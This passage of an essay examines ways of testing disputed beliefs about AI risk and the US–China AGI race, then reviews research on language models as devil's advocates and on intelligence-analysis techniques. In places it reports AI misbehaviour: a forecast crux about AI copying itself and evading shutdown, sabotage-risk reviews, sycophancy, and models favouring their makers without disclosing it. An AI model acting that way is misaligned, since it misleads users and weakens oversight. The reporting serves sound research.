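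The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly events they could observe by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without one. Yet the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

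This figure is low partly because the answer to a question can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer on average. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20 per cent and a sceptic at 1 per cent, and both think a certain warning sign has a 60 per cent chance of appearing. If it appears, the concerned person will move to 26 per cent and the sceptic to 1.5 per cent, a gap of 24.5 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 11 and 0.25 per cent, a gap of 10.75 points. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 19 points, the same as at the start.

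The same is true in general. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the two people's estimates if the event happens, *a*₀ and *b*₀ their estimates if it doesn't, and *q* the probability of the event. As long as the first person's estimate stays the higher one, the expected gap is:

*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀)

If both people accept the same *q*, this equals the present gap, because each person's present estimate is already the average of the two they might hold later. A crux should therefore bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. The event also has to matter to them, and in this study the two groups often cared about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power.

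The groups differed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance of very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about speed, as the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

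The study had 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it shows little about how common either view is. The 5 per cent figure is also only a prediction about how people will react, and they may react differently when the event happens. The institute's researchers later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Questioning the same 22 people again would be useful, because AI has changed a great deal since spring 2023 and their new answers would show whether they had changed their estimates as they said they would.

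### A search for near-term disagreements

Two other opposing camps had the same difficulty outside a formal study. The *AI 2027* camp expects AI to transform the world radically, probably within a decade or so. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI's effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 members of both camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

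In November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. They define "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, and all of them think it will probably not arrive before 2029. They also agree that AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

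These shared forecasts make poor cruxes. Benchmark scores have risen quickly since the statement appeared, but both camps thought this might happen, so the rise gives little reason to prefer either view. The camps disagree about what the scores mean. *AI 2027* treats some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system can do extremely well on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer.

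In the statement, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin improving themselves. The statement has no equally explicit condition for the other side, although ten years without strong AGI would count against people who think it more likely than not in that time. Both camps said they were working on measurements that could tell the two futures apart earlier, but agreeing on these may be difficult. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology has a guide to the essay, with sections on why a middle ground is hard to find and how hard it is to understand one worldview when committed to another.

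A government can act on what the camps agree on without waiting for the measurements. In the statement published on the blog of Asterisk magazine, both camps support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. Believers and sceptics who did not sign the statement may reject these points.

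### A test of whether Beijing would exploit a US slowdown

*An anon asks the question*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, presents a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing to build AGI. One author wrote both parts. The two characters discuss whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether Chinese laboratories think it is feasible and close, whether investors are funding it, and whether the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek was a turning point. The author gives the Skeptic the stronger case, particularly on government policy, in a passage that the forum thread *Comprehensive up-to-date resources* reproduces.

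The dialogue lists good questions for a real test. But an author who writes both parts decides how strong each argument is and when a speaker concedes, so the dissent on both sides is contrived. A real believer might have rejected the questions, and neither speaker has to say what evidence would change his mind.

The claim that Chinese leaders would exploit an American slowdown is a good subject for a real test, because people use it to argue against slowing down. The author of the forum post *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* complains that people answer almost every proposal for a pause by saying that China will build AGI if the United States doesn't. The post also contains the opposite suggestion, that a slower West might allow China to take a safer approach. The two sides could settle on this wording:

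> If the three leading US developers stop training more capable general-purpose models for at least six months, China's central government will act within twelve months of the start of the pause to speed up training of such models in China.

Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises anyone who wants to know whether China takes AGI seriously to ask first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The wording avoids the first problem by referring to the training of models. The protocol would define the other terms:

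- The "leading US developers" are the three companies at the top of a named public index on the day both sides sign.
- The "central government" includes the State Council, its ministries and the central bodies of the Communist Party. A decision by a company or a city counts only if one of these ordered it.
- To "speed up" means to provide money, chips or orders for training beyond anything announced before the slowdown.

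The last definition will probably cause the most argument. China could close the gap by continuing at its old pace while American companies stood still. A believer might call that exploitation, but it would happen whatever Chinese leaders intended, so the two sides should record it as a separate claim.

They then need cruxes:

| Crux | What the believer expects | What the sceptic expects | When the arbiter decides |
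|---|---|---|---|
| Does Beijing run a central programme to train the most capable general-purpose models? | It assigns money or chips for training to named laboratories | Its AI programmes mainly help industry and public services to use AI | 31 December 2027 |
| Does Beijing speed up training when US developers stop? | New central money, chips or orders for training | No such measure, or an offer to accept matching limits | Twelve months after a slowdown begins |

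The first crux doesn't depend on a slowdown, so the two sides can learn something even if none happens. Suppose the believer thinks the main claim is 70 per cent likely and sees a 50 per cent chance that the answer to the first crux is yes. A yes would move him to 85 per cent and a no to 55. The sceptic thinks the claim is 20 per cent likely and sees a 10 per cent chance of a yes. A yes would move her to 47 per cent and a no to 17. They start 50 points apart, and either answer would leave them 38 points apart. Before they sign, the arbiter should check that each person's two later estimates, weighted by the chances that person gives to a yes and a no, average out to the present one.

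If the answer is no, the believer moves only to 55 per cent, because Beijing could be hiding a programme. Both sides should decide in advance how much finding nothing would change their estimates. Otherwise the believer can treat the lack of evidence as a sign of secrecy, and the sceptic can treat it as proof that there is no programme.

The arbiter would treat central budgets, five-year plans, procurement notices and company filings as evidence on the first crux. Estimates of the computing power used in Chinese training runs would also help with the second, if both sides accept their source. Speeches should count for less than spending, since leaders may exaggerate or play down their ambitions.

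Everyone must be able to examine the evidence. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that leading figures from four Chinese AI developers discussed competition with the United States at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, and that an influencer's account released the transcript. Both sides can read the transcript, although it is evidence about laboratories, not the government. The forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes someone who met investors and technologists on a visit to Beijing. He reports "quiet confidence" that China will not fall far behind in the race for AGI, but says he can't share much about the meetings. He may be right, but the protocol should exclude his account because nobody can check it.

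The two sides should work from the Chinese originals. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese technology at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In an interview posted by CSET, the first misconception they list concerns the Chinese term for AGI itself. A translator employed by neither side should therefore prepare the disputed passages and note any phrase with more than one reasonable meaning.

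The timetable and the rules for publication could be as follows:

- By 1 December 2026 both sides sign the wording, the definitions and their numerical predictions, and the arbiter publishes them.
- On 30 June 2027 the arbiter publishes an interim count. Each side may then add one indicator, which applies only to later evidence.
- By 1 March 2028 the arbiter publishes the answer to the first crux, with a statement of findings that both sides sign. Each side adds an interpretation of up to 1,000 words and its new estimates.
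- If no slowdown begins by 31 December 2028, the arbiter reports that the second crux remains untested.
- Neither side releases results early. If one side withdraws, the arbiter publishes with the other and explains why.

A shorter or partial pause would not settle the second crux, because Chinese leaders might not think it worth a response. The arbiter could still count the same indicators after such a pause, which would reveal gaps in the definitions before a longer slowdown began.

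Changes to American restrictions on chip exports could confuse the result. If Washington relaxed them during a slowdown, Chinese laboratories might train larger models without any new decision in Beijing. If it tightened them, Beijing might spend more on training and still get less of it. The two sides should agree beforehand to count decisions by the central government if the restrictions are relaxed, and to report computing power separately if they are tightened.

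Even a clear yes to the second crux would be based on one slowdown under one set of leaders. It also would not show that the slowdown was a mistake, since its safety benefits might be worth a smaller lead.

### Claims that need a counter-report

This design works because the claim is about events that both sides can observe within a few years. Other important race claims can't be checked this way. Nobody can test whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage until one has built it, which would be too late to guide policy. Nor can anyone rerun the past few years to find out whether China would have invested less in AI if American companies had talked less about winning. And if the evidence for a claim is classified, an outside sceptic cannot sign findings based on it.

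A counter-report suits these claims better. Its writers use existing evidence, so they can finish in weeks, and they do not need an opponent to accept the test. Officials with security clearances can write one from secret material. On decisive advantage, for example, the writers could take the government's assessment and list each step between building AGI first and keeping a permanent lead. They might then argue that rivals would steal or copy the system before its owner could use it. The report would show officials which steps have evidence behind them and which are guesses, though it would not settle the question. The rules drawn from Team B also apply, especially equal access to the evidence, a written reply and challenges in both directions.

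The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one is partly a value judgment, which no test can settle. A counter-report can at most separate that judgment from the factual claims about what each government would do with a lead.

The closest thing to a commissioned counter-report in AI is METR's outside review of the sabotage risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such a report assesses the danger that a company's own AI will secretly work against the people who rely on it. Much of the evidence is inside the company, so a critic who sees only the published report can question its logic but not its facts.

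An outside review differs from a counter-report because a reviewer may reasonably conclude that the company's argument is sound, whereas anyone writing a counter-report has to argue against it. A company that invites a reviewer also usually decides what the reviewer may see, a restriction Team B's members did not face. To judge how much such a review achieved, readers need a list of the material the reviewers saw, the points they disputed, and the company's answer or correction to each.

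A sabotage risk report covers a model's behaviour. A company could ask outsiders to challenge its beliefs about its competitors in the same way. It could give them its internal estimates of how far behind the Chinese laboratories are, then publish their critique alongside the company's reply.

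## Language models as devil's advocates

Most of the methods described so far need a person who will disagree with colleagues or superiors, and that person may lose goodwill or a promotion as a result. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no job to lose and can write an objection in seconds. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model can challenge a group so that no member has to take that risk.

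### How the set-up works

A language model acting as devil's advocate needs the question and the group's current view, and it can also receive the discussion as it happens. It can argue against the majority's opinion, as a human devil's advocate does, or against the recommendation of another AI system the group uses. It can post once at the start, at fixed intervals, or whenever a comment seems useful. Some designs, such as the one in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), also let a member privately send the model a doubt, which it rewords and posts as its own.

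*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a defendant's profile and a prediction from an AI system called RiskComp, then discussed the case by text chat. In most groups, the devil's advocate argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. The versions that replied throughout decided when to do so by checking whether a message analyzed the case and whether that analysis supported the view they were arguing against.

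Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The interval barely excludes zero, and with four versions to compare, one such result may be due to chance. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the challenge lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk, or that the model's arguments were too weak to move a majority, though a current model might argue better.

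People in the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Using a model can spare a member the unpopular role of devil's advocate, but the extra argument may still make members think less of one another.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5. Their 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates by pooling what each member knew. After each message, the model scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It posted only if the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. In 46 groups everyone saw the model's messages, and in another 46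 each member received private ones. Under each arrangement, 26 groups chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the model.

This is good evidence for the intervention as a whole, but it doesn't show what the devil's advocacy contributed. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, so part of the gain may come from helping people agree. The members' information also favoured different candidates, so the groups already had the disagreement that a devil's advocate is supposed to supply.

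### Relaying a junior member's doubts

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave one person in each group a reason to fear speaking. The researchers put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Role instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

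Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the discussion with AI, the model posted a counterargument every eight turns. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private relay |
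|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors feel less alone but no safer. Relaying the juniors' own points through the AI was worse than having no AI, because the juniors watched the seniors dismiss those points. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The relay made authentic dissent look contrived, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that contrived dissent is less effective even when the words are the same. The relay also delayed the juniors' points until the model's next turn.

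Group decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so this does not show that the groups should have listened to the juniors. Only twelve juniors gave ratings in each AI condition. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which juniors were less isolated but the effect on decisions was subtle. Two of the juniors' remarks appear almost word for word in both papers, so the papers may share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

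People seem to feel less pressure to pretend to agree with a machine than with other people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment on moral decisions in which participants answered both aloud and on an individual form. When other people influenced them, 56 per cent of their spoken answers differed sharply from their written ones. The figure was 2.6 per cent with an AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with one that did not. Yet participants conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as they did to other people. People who accept a model's objection have therefore probably been persuaded by it, which is good only if the objection is sound.

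### Structured techniques on intelligence questions

A model can also work through a structured analytic technique without joining a discussion. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, includes instructions for several such techniques, including "What If?" analysis, "Red Hat" analysis and an assumptions check. In the assumptions check, the model also builds alternatives from the premises it identifies as fragile. In "Red Hat" analysis, it reconstructs what an actor knows and the pressures and incentives the actor faces.

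*GroundWork* (2026) describes software that leaves the judgment to the analyst. In its intelligence example, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. She writes two competing judgments and uses the software to compare the evidence and assumptions behind them. The researchers evaluated the tool with worked examples like this one and expert feedback, which can show whether analysts would find it useful but not whether it makes their judgments more accurate.

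### Contrived objections

A model told to object plays a role, just as a person appointed devil's advocate does. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their model attacked whichever view the prompt named. According to notes that apply the findings of Artner and colleagues to language models, users may treat such objections as a performance.

A model's objections can be useful whether or not they are sincere, because people can check an argument whoever makes it. Suppose a company believes that its Chinese rivals are six months behind, and a model generates the objection that the gap on one benchmark was two years. A reader can look up the benchmark and find out whether the model made up the figure. But a model can write fifty objections in the time it takes someone to check one, so a group should ask for the few that would most change its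 decision. Otherwise it will probably skim the list and treat the exercise as done.

A model can also build a track record, which few human critics have, because running it repeatedly is cheap. An agency could have it agree with or object to several hundred past judgments, then count how often it objected to wrong ones and to correct ones. A reader needs those two rates to apply Bayes' rule to a new objection. The outcomes must be more recent than the model's training text, because a model trained on accounts of 7 October, for example, will easily find fault with the Israeli assessment of Hamas.

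### Agreeing with the user

Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because training rewards answers that users rate highly. Telling a model to object may only hide this tendency. The model may raise objections that the user can easily answer, or drop a good one when the user pushes back. Choosing a more capable model may not help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separately measures whether models reach the right conclusion from data and whether they keep to it under pressure. It warns that selecting models for their ability to reach the right conclusion may favor those that abandon it more readily under pressure.

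A group can measure how much a model's answer depends on the user's opinion by asking the same question twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance that China is racing to AGI when the user believes it, and 40 per cent when the user doubts it, the 30-point difference comes from the user's opinion, not the evidence. The group could then leave its own opinion out of the prompt, although a long strategy document usually reveals it.

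### Sharing the premise under test

This is the hardest problem to fix, because a model may have learned the mistaken premise from the same texts as the people it advises. It may also lack the fact that would expose the mistake. Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few previous offences. It was right about only 48 per cent of such defendants, compared with 66 per cent of defendants overall. The devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained it, and it did not reliably improve groups' decisions about those defendants. In one group it asked the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but nobody in the chat had the information to answer it.

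Running the model again helps only with premises it sometimes finds. Suppose it finds a hidden premise in 30 per cent of runs on average. If every premise is equally easy to find and the runs are independent, ten runs will find a given premise 97 per cent of the time. But the average would also be 30 per cent if the model found half of the premises in 60 per cent of runs and never found the other half. In that case, ten runs, or even a thousand, would find only about half of the premises.

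Using several companies' models may fill some of these gaps, though the companies train them on much of the same public text. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people received advice from panels of AIs. Small panels led to more accurate decisions than a single AI, but larger panels did not improve them further. People relied too much on panels that agreed, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A group should therefore look at where the models disagree and treat their agreement as weak evidence.

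Giving a model new material is likely to help more than adding more models. An analyst testing the AGI race narrative could give the model Chinese budgets and policy documents in the original Chinese, then ask which of the narrative's premises they contradict. Someone who really doubts the narrative should then read the model's list and add what is missing.

### When a laboratory's own model tests its case for racing

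An AI laboratory would naturally use its own model as the devil's advocate, since that model already has access to the company's documents. But the arguments for racing also support the company's strategy, and there is evidence that some models are biased towards the companies that made them.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, came close to testing this. They showed models a tweet by Gary Marcus arguing that language models will not lead to AGI, and asked for the probability that some company would reach AGI with them anyway. They changed only the company tagged in the tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, their maker, and mostly did not disclose this influence in their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

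A model can also favour its maker through the evidence it selects. In another test, the user was thinking of leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one and asked for relevant research. One paper, on how employees can make their work more meaningful, supports accepting the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A counter-report with the same bias could mislead its readers even if every statement in it were true.

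*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own controversies, on a scale where 0 is no favouritism and 1 is the maximum. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. It found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

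These effects are mostly small. For all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested was the least biased, though Finke and Casper note that newer models may be better at recognising a test. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so their results do not give a fair ranking of companies. Neither team asked a model to judge a company's reasons for racing, where the bias could be larger or absent. But even a small bias matters if a company uses the model for every review, because the errors will all be in the same direction.

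Hiding the company's name can reduce a model's bias in simple tasks. Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers that carried false labels naming the model behind each one, and the agents tended to favour some labels over others. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. A company's strategy is harder to disguise, but reviewers can put a rival's name on the same plan and see whether the model's criticism becomes harsher.

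Finke and Casper advise researchers to use models from more than one company on politically sensitive topics, or no model at all. A laboratory won't want to send its plans to a competitor, but it could run a competitor's open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That model might still not be neutral, because Meta, Google and DeepSeek, which release such models, have their own stakes in the race.

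Someone outside the laboratory's leadership should also write the prompts and keep every answer. Otherwise, the laboratory could run the model fifty times, choose the mildest objection, and report that its strategy survived the test.

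## Whether structured techniques make intelligence judgments more accurate

American intelligence agencies promote structured techniques but have hardly tested them, and they know little about how often their analysts use them. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods in 2014, and none of the interviewees' agencies routinely counted how often the techniques were used. The agencies graded samples of finished papers for quality, but the graders did not look specifically at the techniques or try to score accuracy.

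### How often analysts use the techniques

The same researchers read 63 finished papers and counted those that openly used at least one technique. The papers came from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates.

| Papers | Number read | Openly used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 (21%) |
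| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| CIA and DIA papers on four subjects, 2013 | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Overall, structured techniques appeared in 18 of the 63 papers, or 29 per cent. The share would probably be lower across all intelligence writing, because the researchers chose mostly long papers, where they expected to find the techniques. Some analysts may have used a technique while drafting without mentioning it, but nearly all the CIA assessments included a note on the analysts' methods.

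Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios. Only one relied on a key assumptions check and one on competing teams, and none openly used a devil's advocate. The papers without structured techniques usually predicted a single outcome and assumed that current trends would continue. Those with techniques did better at considering alternatives and at separating assumptions from judgments. The key assumptions paper, for example, examined four premises behind a widely shared judgment. For each premise, it set out the evidence for and against, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if the premise were wrong. The competing-teams paper was less helpful because it didn't say whether the two teams really disagreed or had simply taken assigned sides.

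Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right. They cite two experiments from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. A vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely, so people who imagine several futures can give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Heuer and Pherson reply that the agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That defence is reasonable, but it means the wider range of outcomes in these papers is not evidence of better prediction.

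Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and about a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had taken training courses or thought the techniques were valuable were more likely to use them. Time pressure made no significant difference, although almost everyone in the RAND interviews said many analysts found the techniques too slow. Some analysts may cite a lack of time when they actually doubt the techniques are worth the effort, but a survey of 80 people could also miss a modest effect of time pressure.

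### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Coulthart also reviewed the research on 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). By 2023 reviewers still accepted the first two but no longer found support for ACH, which had undergone several controlled tests since Coulthart wrote.

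The support for brainstorming is conditional, because Coulthart found that people are less creative when they work face to face. A group listing its assumptions would therefore do better if each member wrote a list alone before the group combined them.

Heuer devised ACH, and in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps, but the core is a table:

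1. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.
2. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
3. She removes evidence that fits all the explanations about equally well.
4. She adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.

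The third step addresses a real problem, and would have removed evidence like the photograph of a lorry outside an Iraqi munitions depot.

The fourth step is harder to defend because it counts only the evidence against each explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example with five pieces of evidence in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Four strongly support the first explanation and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. The second explanation has almost no support and one mild contradiction, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any evidence came in.

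### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to take their organisation's half-day ACH course and then use the method, and let the others work as they liked. Everyone worked on the same invented problem, in which a captive belongs to one of four tribes that make up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he belongs to the Conda, 31 per cent for the Dengo, 15 per cent for the Bango and 8 per cent for the Acanda.

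In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report one experiment.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Conda | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
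| Took base rates into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH helped people recognise which facts were useful, but this did not lead them to better answers. One likely reason is that so few used the base rates. If the four tribes had been equal in size, the same Bayes calculation would have given the Acanda a 36 per cent chance and the Conda 33 per cent. An analyst who judged all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would therefore have chosen the Acanda, which was the least likely answer.

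The experiment was too small to show whether ACH helps people choose correctly. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better. The result for the probabilities is more informative, because its interval runs from an error 2 points smaller with ACH to one 11 points larger, which makes a substantial benefit on this problem unlikely.

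Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Supporters of ACH could object that the study therefore did not test the method as designed. It did test ACH as newly trained analysts practise it, which is what an agency gets when it pays for a course. The analysts also had good reason to ignore the rule, because the evidence in favour was relevant. Coulthart had already found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

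Another objection is that real intelligence problems are nothing like this one. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. Their answer is persuasive for the scoring step, but less so for the earlier step, in which analysts list the possible explanations. The instructions listed the four tribes, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, such as the possibility in 2002 that Saddam had disarmed.

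### Other tests of the method

Other experiments have mostly been unfavourable too:

- Robert Folker tried structured hypothesis testing on analysts at American military commands in 2000, as Artner and colleagues recount. It markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other.
- In an experiment by the Mitre Corporation with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, but only among those with no background in intelligence. The professionals had shown less of it to begin with.
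- Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The probabilities given by those who used ACH were no more consistent with one another than those of people who used no technique.

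Mandel, a prominent critic of structured techniques, took part in two of the tests described here, so it matters that Whitesmith reached a similar result without him. Folker's successful experiment is the main evidence that ACH improves accuracy, but the other half of his study counts against that result.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. In a test published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of explanations. About two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against each explanation, and a fifth relied only on the evidence that fitted. However, the test materials already labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent, so participants didn't have to interpret ambiguous evidence themselves.

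### Opposite biases and noise

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made a broader case against the techniques in 2018, in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*. They argue that biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, while a typical technique pushes in only one direction. A push against a bias helps only if it is less than twice the size of the bias. If analysts' estimates are 10 points too high on average, lowering them by 15 leaves them 5 points too low, which is an improvement, but lowering them by 25 leaves them 15 points too low, which is worse than doing nothing.

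Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. The analysts knew more than their cautious probabilities suggested. Techniques that make people doubt their conclusions would make such forecasts less accurate.

The second part of the argument concerns noise, which is the unpredictable variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Splitting a judgment into many small ratings looks rigorous, but each rating is another judgment that two analysts may make differently. The usual formula for the average squared error combines the two problems:

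error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. With a bias of 10 points and noise of 10, the error is 100 + 100 = 200. If a technique halves the bias to 5 but raises the noise to 14, the error rises to 25 + 196 = 221. The estimates are then worse overall, even though the technique reduced bias as its designers intended.

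There is some evidence for this in the tribes experiment. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine people in the other group whose scoring the researchers could check. The five-point scale also lost information. Twenty of the ACH users ended up with at least two tribes tied, although the problem gave exact percentages. But one experiment with ACH can't show that every technique adds this much noise. A key assumptions check asks for far fewer ratings, and nobody has measured how consistently people make them.

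### Whether transparency is enough

Practitioners often answer that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer recommends analysis of competing hypotheses for controversial subjects partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what the analysts considered. A reader who can see the assumptions behind a judgment can replace one of them and work out what changes. A policymaker may value this even if the technique doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

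Readers can use the written steps of a structured technique to check an analyst's reasoning only if those steps produced the conclusion. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own final table, so the table would have misled anyone who used it to check how they reasoned. Many of the scenario papers in the RAND sample had a related fault, because they did not explain how the scenarios were developed.

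A technique can improve transparency if it asks for reasons as well as scores. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 students, some of whom used a version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that also required them to write down their premises and answer critical questions about them. These students stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used ordinary ACH. The sample was tiny, but the result favours a plain list of premises over a table of numbers, and readers can disagree with a premise more easily than with a score of −1.

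### Considering the opposite, and premortems

Two simpler methods take minutes and need no table. The first is to consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, students with strong views on capital punishment read research on whether it deterred murder. Asking some students to be fair and unbiased did little good. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same research the same way if it had found the opposite. These students were much less inclined to find fault only with the evidence they disliked.

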